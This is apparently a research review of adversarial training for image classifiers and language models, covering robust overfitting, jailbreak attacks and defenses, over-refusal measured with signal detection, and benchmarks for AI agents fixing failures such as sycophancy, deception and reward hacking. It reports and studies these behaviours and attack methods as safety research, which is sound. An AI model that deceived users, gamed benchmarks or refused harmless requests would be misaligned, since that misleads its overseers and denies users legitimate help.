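$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the wrong answer. The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ to the image that raises the loss most without moving any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer problem is to adjust the network to classify these changed images correctly. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an $\epsilon$ of 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so each one can change by at most 8.

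Solving the inner problem exactly takes too long for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and others proposed in 2014, takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

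Projected gradient descent (PGD), which a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and others made standard, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big).$$

If a pixel value has moved too far, clipping brings it back within the limit. PGD finds more damaging changes than FGSM, but it needs a new gradient for every step. Compared with ordinary training, an epoch takes about twice as much computation with FGSM and roughly ten times as much with ten-step PGD.

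### Random starting points

One-step training fell out of favor because networks trained this way resisted one-step attacks but failed against multi-step ones. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived it with a small change, taking the FGSM step from a random alteration of the image within the allowed range instead of from the original. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against a strong PGD attack from 0% to 44%, and a slightly larger step raised it to 46%.

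With this method, they trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for the 2017 version of PGD training. Most of the speedup came from general training techniques, such as a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes, and almost 51% in a longer run of just over an hour. One-step training was therefore about three times as fast as PGD training, but the network it produced was slightly less robust.

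One-step training with random starting points was also fragile, and robust accuracy was 0% again when Wong and colleagues set the step size to twice $\epsilon$. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. They suspected that earlier one-step training had failed because it used too narrow a range of alterations, and that random starting points supplied the missing variety.

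Later that year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that random starting points only raise the $\epsilon$ at which one-step training fails. It worked up to $\epsilon$ = 6/255 without them and 9/255 with them, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Wong and colleagues had tested their fix on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it worked, but the flaw returned with slightly larger alterations.

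Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts don't help by adding variety. They removed the variety from PGD training by making every pixel value move by exactly $\epsilon$ up or down, and robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They think a random start helps because it makes the average alteration smaller, roughly equivalent to a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. One-step training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as training with random starts (45.4% against 45.6%).

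### Why robust accuracy falls to zero

FGSM treats the loss as rising linearly as the image changes. The following invented example shows the loss of two networks at three distances along the FGSM direction.

| | No change | Half the allowed change | Full allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss follows a straight line | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Loss follows a bent curve | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

For the network in the first row, FGSM jumps to the most damaging point, and training there makes the network more robust. For the other network, FGSM jumps over the peak and lands on an image the network classifies easily. Training on that image leaves the peak in place, where a multi-step attack would find it. A network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by bending the curve so that the one-step attack misses the peak.

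Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this switch during training. They measured how closely the loss gradient at an image aligns with the gradient at a random nearby point. A value of 1 means the loss is close to a straight line, and 0 means the two gradients are perpendicular. Around epoch 23, this alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy against PGD on test images fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

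This looks a lot like reward hacking, with accuracy against FGSM as the proxy and accuracy against PGD as the gold measure. The proxy doubled in the same epoch that the gold measure fell to zero. A developer who tracked only accuracy against the training attack would have seen a sudden improvement.

The collapse doesn't require a large network. It also happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies faint noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not find particular filters to blame, so they added a general penalty to the loss:

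$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random alteration within the allowed range. With this penalty, called GradAlign, one-step training did not collapse at any size of alteration they tried, up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. The penalty made training about three times as slow as plain one-step training, so it used up much of the time that one-step training saves.

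*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved two versions every 100 batches: the current parameters and a running average of past ones. The average stayed robust while the current parameters did not. In runs released with an existing benchmark, the average lost robustness many epochs after the current parameters did, or not at all. The training procedure already keeps this average, so using it takes little extra computation, but in a long run it may still lose robustness before training ends.

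### Robust overfitting

PGD training avoids this sudden collapse in the standard CIFAR-10 setting, but it still overfits gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks well past the usual stopping point and tested them on new images using the same kind of attack as in training. On CIFAR-10, robust error on the new images fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling.

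The table gives their results for PGD training on four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The ordinary errors are measured on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end | Ordinary error at the most robust point | Ordinary error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
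| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the three smaller collections, ordinary error fell slightly while robust error rose, so a developer who tested only on unaltered images would have had a reason to keep training. The ImageNet figures are less precise. Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released network, whose robust error started at 66.4%, fell to 62.7% and then rose. The final figure also varied a lot from epoch to epoch.

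Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the error curves smoother, but the rise was the same and the lowest error reached was worse. Larger networks had lower robust error throughout, but it still rose late in training. In ordinary training, by contrast, developers commonly train large networks for as long as they can because performance on new images tends to keep improving.

Robust overfitting is harder to detect than catastrophic overfitting because it shows up only on images that the network has not trained on. A developer can detect catastrophic overfitting by running a stronger attack on a few training images. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues made the FGSM step small enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting, robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic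 overfitting, but robustness still fell slightly in longer runs.

### TRADES and early stopping

Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between training methods. In 2019, Hongyang Zhang and others introduced TRADES, which minimizes

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is an altered version of the image $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second uses KL divergence to penalize any change in the network's predictions when the image is altered, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and researchers generally saw this as a substantial improvement on PGD training.

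When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a full training schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The public code for TRADES stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, close to the point where robust error is lowest. Rice and colleagues then gave PGD training, a method from 2017, the same advantage by using the point in training where its robust error was lowest. With the same type of network and the same attack as in the TRADES paper, PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than that of TRADES. With a somewhat stronger attack, the figures were 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

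Early stopping therefore accounted for the apparent advantage of TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains from virtually all recent improvements to adversarial training. A close comparison with one leading method cannot establish so broad a claim, but it does show that two years of reported progress could largely reflect when researchers stopped training.

They acknowledged that they had chosen the stopping point for this comparison by looking at the test images. Picking the lowest of many test results can make a method look better than it is. To check how much this mattered, they set aside 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. Robust error on the test images was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose the stopping point using the test images. Both figures are higher than 43.2% because this check used a smaller network. The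 small bias in this check makes a large bias in the main result unlikely.

### Explanations for robust overfitting

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute this overfitting to the labels. Training requires the network to be fully certain that an altered photograph of a cat shows a cat. If the cat already looked a bit like a dog, a more reasonable answer after the alteration might be 60% cat and 40% dog. The network can become certain about such images by memorizing them, but this doesn't help with new images and may make the network less robust on those.

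Networks have the capacity to memorize this much. When the researchers gave every image a random label, TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Two other findings support their explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur when $\epsilon$ was small, and small alterations should make fewer labels doubtful. The images with the highest losses were also largely the same in two separately trained networks.

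Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, also focus on hard images but find that difficulty depends on the network. They trained 60 networks of each type, using six methods, and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust point. MobileNet-V2, a small type of network, had 8,979 such images out of 50,000, while the largest type they tested had 1,559. They argue that a network may be unable to represent the features needed to classify some images robustly, and that training it to give confident answers on those images makes it fit their noise instead. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network and find similar behavior in experiments with real images.

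In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by removing images from training. Robust overfitting persisted when they removed images with high losses around epoch 100 but disappeared when they removed images with low losses. They argue that as a network gets more robust, the attack becomes too weak to make some images difficult, and that continuing to fit these easy images causes robust overfitting.

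These accounts may be partly compatible. Yu and colleagues found that the most harmful images were mainly ones whose losses had become low only after epoch 100. Hard images that the network had just memorized would show the same late drop in loss. But if memorizing hard images were the whole cause, removing the high-loss images at epoch 100 should have helped more than it did.

Another explanation concerns the features a network learns rather than the images it learns from. Some features, such as wheels, appear in more than one class. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how much a network relied on these shared features. Reliance on them grew until robust accuracy peaked, at epoch 108 of 200, and declined afterward. A wheel helps to distinguish a car from a frog, but it also makes "truck" more likely. When the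 label gives "car" a probability of 1, the network can lower its training loss by ignoring wheels and relying on something only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. If an attack then disrupts that feature, the network has fewer others by which to identify the car.

The evidence for this account is mostly correlational, so robustness and reliance on shared features could both decline for some other reason. The account does fit well with the explanation based on labels. Both imply that softer labels, which assign some probability to other classes, should reduce robust overfitting.

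### Remedies and what remains unsolved

Softer labels do help. Dong and colleagues penalized the network for departing from a running average of its own predictions for each training image, a technique called temporal ensembling. They compared this with label smoothing, which softens all labels by the same amount, and with a combination of distillation and weight averaging. In distillation, a network learns to match the predictions of another, called the teacher. Weight averaging uses the average of the parameters from different points in training. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a medium-sized network. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks.

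| Training | Highest, PGD | End of training, PGD | End of training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 52.6% | 44.9% | 41.8% |
| Label smoothing | 53.7% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 54.9% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.8% | 54.8% | 49.6% |

The last two methods reduced the loss of robustness late in training from almost 8 points to about 1. They also raised peak robustness, which early stopping can't do. The end-of-training figures are more trustworthy because the researchers used test images to choose the peaks. Under AutoAttack, the best of these networks still misclassified about half of the test images.

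More data helped too. Rice and colleagues tried several common remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large parameters and training on partly masked or blended images, and none clearly beat early stopping. The exception was adding 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier. Together with early stopping, this lowered the smaller network's robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. Without early stopping, the error swung widely from epoch to epoch and averaged 47.1%. The benefit of extra data is consistent with theoretical work reviewed in More, Das and colleagues' *Does Order Matter* (2026), which found that learning to be robust can require far more labeled data than ordinary learning, even in simple settings.

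Distillation can also make robust overfitting worse, depending on the teacher. In Lee and Chung's experiments, a network that learned from an earlier, more robust version of itself overfitted less, while one that learned from an overfitted version lost more robustness. A stronger teacher was not reliably better. If a large teacher is confident about images that a small network can't learn robustly, the small network memorizes noise to match that confidence. A teacher that is uncertain about those images does less harm, so Lee and Chung suggest considering that uncertainty when choosing a teacher.

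By 2026, developers could avoid most of the damage, but researchers had not agreed on the cause. Wei and colleagues call the inner workings of adversarial training an open problem, and Lee and Chung still list robust overfitting among its main limitations. Compared with the cycles in language models, this is a fairly good outcome. Early stopping is simple and has kept working since 2020, partly because developers can measure robust accuracy on held-out images at any point in training.

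### Latent adversarial training

Applying adversarial training to language models is harder because text consists of separate tokens. Nobody can change a word by 8/255, and searching through combinations of tokens at every training step takes a great deal of computation. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective as

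$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{H} \in \mathcal{B}(H(x),\,\epsilon)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x; \tilde{H}), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $H(x)$ is the model's activations at one layer, and $\tilde{H}$ is an altered version within a distance $\epsilon$ of them. The first term preserves the right output on the normal prompt. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to give the right output even under the alteration most likely to produce the wrong one. Activations vary continuously, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. The hope is that differently worded attacks have similar effects inside the model, so training against those effects also protects against attacks nobody has written yet.

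Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tested this on two older chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They compared LAT with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which alters the numerical representations of the input tokens, and with their own method. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over six kinds of attack, and three measures of usefulness.

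| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Score on harmless prompts | Grade-school math | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Original | 17% | 78% | 24% | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 | LAT | 0.2% | 13% | 8% | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 | CAT | 19% | 67% | 22% | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | Le and colleagues' method | 14% | 79% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | Original | 21% | 99% | 75% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 | LAT | 1% | 92% | 46% | 0.76 |
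| Llama 3 | CAT | 8% | 92% | 68% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 | Le and colleagues' method | 2% | 99% | 74% | 0.73 |

The resistance that LAT produced clearly carried over to attacks absent from training, because LAT trains on altered activations, while five of the six kinds of attack alter the prompt and the sixth submits the harmful request unchanged. But much of Llama 2's resistance may have come simply from the model becoming nearly useless. Llama 3 kept more of its abilities, although it lost over a third of its math score, and LAT led to refusals of nearly every prompt in a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

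CAT made Llama 2 more resistant to some kinds of attack but less resistant to others. For one kind, the attack success rate rose from 15% to 37%. On average, the trained model was slightly easier to attack than the original. A developer who tested only the kinds of attack that CAT had made less successful would have concluded that the training worked.

Le and colleagues propose a method that uses no harmful prompts. They trained each model to agree with 45 statements describing good traits, such as choosing words with care, and to disagree with 21 describing bad ones, while altering its activations to push it toward the opposite answers. When they reversed the target answers on Llama 3, most attacks succeeded more often than against the original model, so the content of the statements mattered. On sets of harmful requests not covered in any of the training, their method reduced Llama 3's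 failures from 6.9% to 2.6%.

That last comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't show that the method generalizes better than LAT. The method also did little for Llama 2, and it over-refused almost as often as LAT did. Tuning it for more resistance reduced usefulness further, with Llama 3's conversation score falling from 0.79 to 0.47. Still, on Llama 3 the method seems to balance resistance and usefulness better than LAT, with a small fraction of the training data.

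As with images, researchers have also tried using attacks that take less computation during training. He and colleagues studied language models that work as classifiers, such as content moderators. They estimate that an eight-step search for damaging activations takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. To reduce this, they ran the search on a trimmed copy of the model and applied the result to the full one. Careless trimming made the attack much weaker, so they kept the internal units that most affected the loss. They also updated only a tiny share of the parameters. Together, these changes reduced computation by about 30% per training step, with a moderate loss of robustness.

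The defense left the model vulnerable when it corrected the activations of only the last token, because the model also uses information from earlier tokens to compute its answer. Correcting a longer stretch of tokens worked much better.

### How far the analogy with robust overfitting holds

The results for language models don't show robust overfitting. Le and colleagues compared finished models, so their figures can't show whether resistance to attacks peaked earlier in training and then declined. The version of their method that they call "overfit" was less useful than the standard version, but it resisted attacks at least as well in nearly every test.

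Llama 2's loss of usefulness also differs from overfitting. As the CIFAR-10 networks lost robustness, their accuracy on unaltered images improved slightly. With Llama 2, LAT almost eliminated successful attacks but ruined the model's performance on ordinary tasks. This more closely resembles the overcorrection in refusal training, or the effect of a badly chosen $\beta$ in TRADES.

CAT's uneven results have more in common with catastrophic overfitting, where a network resists the attack used in training but fails against others. The resemblance is loose, though. The image classifiers lost all their robustness within an epoch, and researchers traced this to a bend in the loss curve that FGSM's single step skipped. Nobody has shown that something similar happened inside Llama 2.

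The limit $\epsilon$ also means something different in the two settings. For images, it defines exactly which alterations the network should withstand, and a person can confirm that the altered picture still shows a cat. For activations, nobody knows which prompts, if any, would produce a given alteration, or how many real attacks fall outside the limit. New data is also harder to separate from a new attack in language models, because a reworded harmful request can be both. To test a language model for robust overfitting, researchers would need to fix one kind of attack, keep some harmful requests out of training, and measure how well the model resists the attack on those requests throughout a long training run.

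## How evaluations mistake a moved flaw for a removed one

Few evaluations of language models are that thorough, and several of the fixes described so far looked better than they were because of how people tested them. Developers usually treat a flaw as fixed when their tests no longer detect it. If the tests cover only part of the model's behavior, a flaw that has moved outside that part gives the same good result as one that is gone.

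### Common faults in measurement

The simplest fault in an evaluation is counting one kind of error and ignoring its opposite. Buchan's steering experiment, for example, would have looked like a pure gain on a test containing only false statements. XSTest fills a similar gap in tests that contain only harmful requests.

A moved flaw is harder to notice when the evaluation resembles the training signal. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update counted thumbs-up clicks just after training had begun to reward them. AI judges can have the same problem. GPT-4 was a fairly independent judge of DPO's summaries because it played no part in the training, but the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment was much less independent because the training judges had copied its reasoning.

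Most fixes also have a setting that controls their strength, such as $\beta$ or the number of safety examples, so each has a trade-off curve. Comparing one point from each of two curves can't show which curve is better. For example, Le and colleagues' method compared well with latent adversarial training on Llama 3 at one setting but made the model much less useful at another.

A weak baseline makes any new method look good. TRADES seemed to beat PGD training until Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training at its best point, as had been done with TRADES. Bugs can weaken a baseline just as poor tuning can, as when the code for some KL penalties computed the wrong gradient.

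Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score adds luck to the result. Rice and colleagues found that this changed their figures by only 0.2 points, but the bias grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 150 training methods would all score 50% in the long run, and each is tested on 200 questions. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of them will typically score about 59%. Reporting that score would overstate the method's performance by about nine points.

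Defenses also look strong when researchers test them only against attacks they already know, as one-step adversarial training did until multi-step attacks defeated it.

### Refusal as a signal-detection problem

Signal detection theory can distinguish a model that has become better at recognizing harmful requests from one that just refuses more readily. Psychologists use it to measure separately how well an observer tells a signal from noise and how readily the observer reports a signal. Here the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal.

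Suppose each request produces some level of apparent danger inside the model, and the model refuses when that level passes a threshold. Assume that the levels for harmless requests follow a normal distribution, and that the levels for harmful requests follow another with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

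$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful requests refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless requests refused}).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves $d'$ the same.

Take three invented models:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Calculation | $d'$ |
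|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 1.645 − (−0.524) | 2.17 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 1.282 − (−1.645) | 2.93 |
| C | 99% | 56% | 2.326 − 0.151 | 2.18 |

On a test that contains only harmful requests, C scores best and B scores worst. But A and C distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones equally well, and C just has a lower threshold for refusing. If a developer turned A into C, failures on this test would fall from 5% to 1%, although the model would have learned nothing about which requests are dangerous. The improvement would come entirely from the lower threshold, which would also make the model refuse 26 more of every hundred harmless requests.

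B is the best of the three at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If its developer lowered the threshold until it refused 99% of harmful requests, as C does, B would refuse about 27% of harmless ones, half of C's rate. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which $d'$ doesn't measure.

The same calculation helps evaluate Xue and colleagues' repair to refusal training. When the harmless training examples were general instructions from Alpaca, the model refused 98.6% of harmful prompts and 99.9% of hard harmless ones, for a $d'$ of about −0.9. When they were prompts made from the refusal triggers, it refused 92% and 59%, for a $d'$ of about 1.2. On a test with only harmful prompts, the repair would look like a step backward. By this measure, the model had become much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just more lenient. The exact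 values are not very reliable, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks.

The equal-spread assumption can also fail. Suppose the danger levels of harmful requests average 2.5 and vary 1.5 times as much as those of harmless ones. A threshold that refuses 30% of harmless requests then refuses 91% of harmful ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.8. Raising the threshold to refuse only 5% of harmless requests lowers the refusal rate for harmful ones to 72% and increases $d'$ to 2.2, even though the model is no better at telling the two apart. Evaluators can avoid this error by measuring both refusal rates at several thresholds and plotting the curve.

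Extreme rates also make $d'$ unstable. If C's 99% came from 100 harmful prompts, two more failures would lower its $d'$ from 2.18 to 1.73. $d'$ is therefore more useful for checking whether a threshold has moved than for ranking models.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark score can also rise because the model has become generally more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

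They began with 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. For 26 chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.

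| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by an AI judge | 79% |
| AdvGLUE | Understanding text with typos and other alterations | 66% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get past safeguards | −31% |
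| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The top three safety benchmarks in the table therefore behaved much like tests of capability, and Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They found it hard to predict which ones would be. For example, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs and accuracy on images under PGD attack both count as tests of robustness, but the first correlated with ordinary accuracy at 98% and the second at −42%.

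Calibration provides the clearest explanation of how such a link can arise. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is right, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence})^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})\big]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

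where accuracy means the share of right answers at each level of confidence. Imagine a model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model always reports 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is only about 0.10, because the second term rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. A measure based on the first term alone correlated at 20%.

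These correlations compare different models, so a benchmark could still be useful for testing a fix on one model. If a training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its size or its other abilities, the gain may well be real. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed helps, but they argue that people stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, they criticize Google DeepMind for reporting part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result, when its designers had included that part only as an ordinary question-answering control. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since one that returned random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

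The correlations also describe the models of 2024 and can change as training changes. More capable models were more sycophantic in that sample, but OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking benchmarks as new training methods come into use, which seems like good advice. Their broader conclusion that safety researchers should move away from problems that scale may solve seems less well supported, because a safety property can improve with capability and still be too weak when a model is released.

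### Why progress against attacks is hard to measure

Research on attacks has the worst measurement problems. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) argues that moving from image classifiers to language models made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The limit of 8/255 on changes to an image has no equivalent for text. A jailbreak can be any text at all, and it succeeds if the response is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Some successes are also meaningless. If a user pastes in a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, the response contains nothing the user didn't already have.

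The search for attacks has also become weaker. Automated searches through text are so inefficient that people still find better jailbreaks by hand. A defense may therefore survive an automated attack only because the search was poor.

The resemblance problem also arises in judging the results. Since nobody can write down what counts as harmful, researchers use a language model to judge responses. If a defense filters responses with a similar model, it can score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful responses as the filter. Many judging programs err the other way and count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. When a company owns the judge model and updates it without notice, nobody else can repeat the test.

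One reply that Rando and colleagues consider is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They grant that this may be true for typical attacks but see barely any improvement against the worst ones. The difference matters because attackers can keep trying. If a defense cuts the chance that a random jailbreak works from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent jailbreaks still has about a 63% chance of at least one success, down from near certainty.

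Another reply is that researchers have simply moved from toy problems to the real one. This seems partly right, and it makes this report's title too strong. A defense that forces attackers to make a thousand attempts instead of a hundred is useful, especially if the developer can detect and block people who keep trying. The report's stronger argument is that researchers often can't tell whether they have made progress.

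In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that later evaluations broke most of the improvised defenses for image classifiers, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out. To avoid repeating this with LLMs, they want researchers to divide the problem into parts small enough to measure, use open models that others can test, and compare results on shared leaderboards.

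Better evaluations would measure one type of harm at a time. Some benchmarks combine dangerous requests with requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to refuse. Suppose a benchmark has 300 dangerous requests and 100 copyright requests. If attacks on one model succeed for 10% of the dangerous requests and 90% of the copyright requests, its overall attack success rate is 30%. If attacks on a second model succeed for 25% of each, its overall rate is lower, although it gives dangerous help two and a half times as often.

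Simpler objectives are risky too, because researchers can spend years improving a narrow score that has little to do with real attacks. One such objective was robustness to image changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, and after a decade networks still fail at it. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend using narrow tests alongside broad ones, which seems like the right balance, because failing a narrow, well-defined test reveals a weakness in a defense even though passing doesn't prove it safe.

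Even a well-defined test can mislead if the code is wrong. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, introduced a toolbox with 12 kinds of attack and a companion package of 13 judges, and corrected several errors common in earlier software. One error concerns attacks that search for harmful sequences of tokens. Suppose a search finds that the tokens "sun" and "flower" in a row break a model. If the software that divides text into tokens turns "sunflower" into a single token, nobody can carry out this attack by typing. Earlier programs checked for such cases only within the attacker's own text and missed those where it meets the rest of the conversation. The toolbox's stricter check caught extra impossible sequences in 94% of 3,000 runs of one popular attack.

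This correction and others to how the software handled tokens raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the models, prompts and attack algorithm unchanged. The earlier code had made those models look more robust than they were. An error this large could easily hide a defense's effect or make a useless defense seem to work. The toolbox also records how much computation each attack uses, since a defense can seem to improve only because the tester stopped the attack sooner. It also includes tests for over-refusal, which are missing from the four other toolboxes in its comparison.

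### Automated researchers and benchmark scores

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship program that makes these faults unusually easy to see. In it, AI agents had to fix one alignment failure at a time by raising benchmark scores. The agents tried 1,601 training methods, so any weakness in a benchmark had many chances to show up.

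The study covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. The agents therefore had to improve every benchmark at once. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, while a method that closes 40% on all three scores 40%.

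Other precautions addressed faults described above. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark for each failure was hidden from them entirely. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, math or following instructions. The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks with the model under test and rates its worst behavior from 1 to 10.

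The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and improved the Petri ratings in almost every case. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the benchmarks, but not that they removed the flaws. The best method for sycophancy closed 26% of the gap, and the best method for deception lowered the Petri rating from 7.5 to about 5.7.

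Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. For each of these failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning scores was the highest of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

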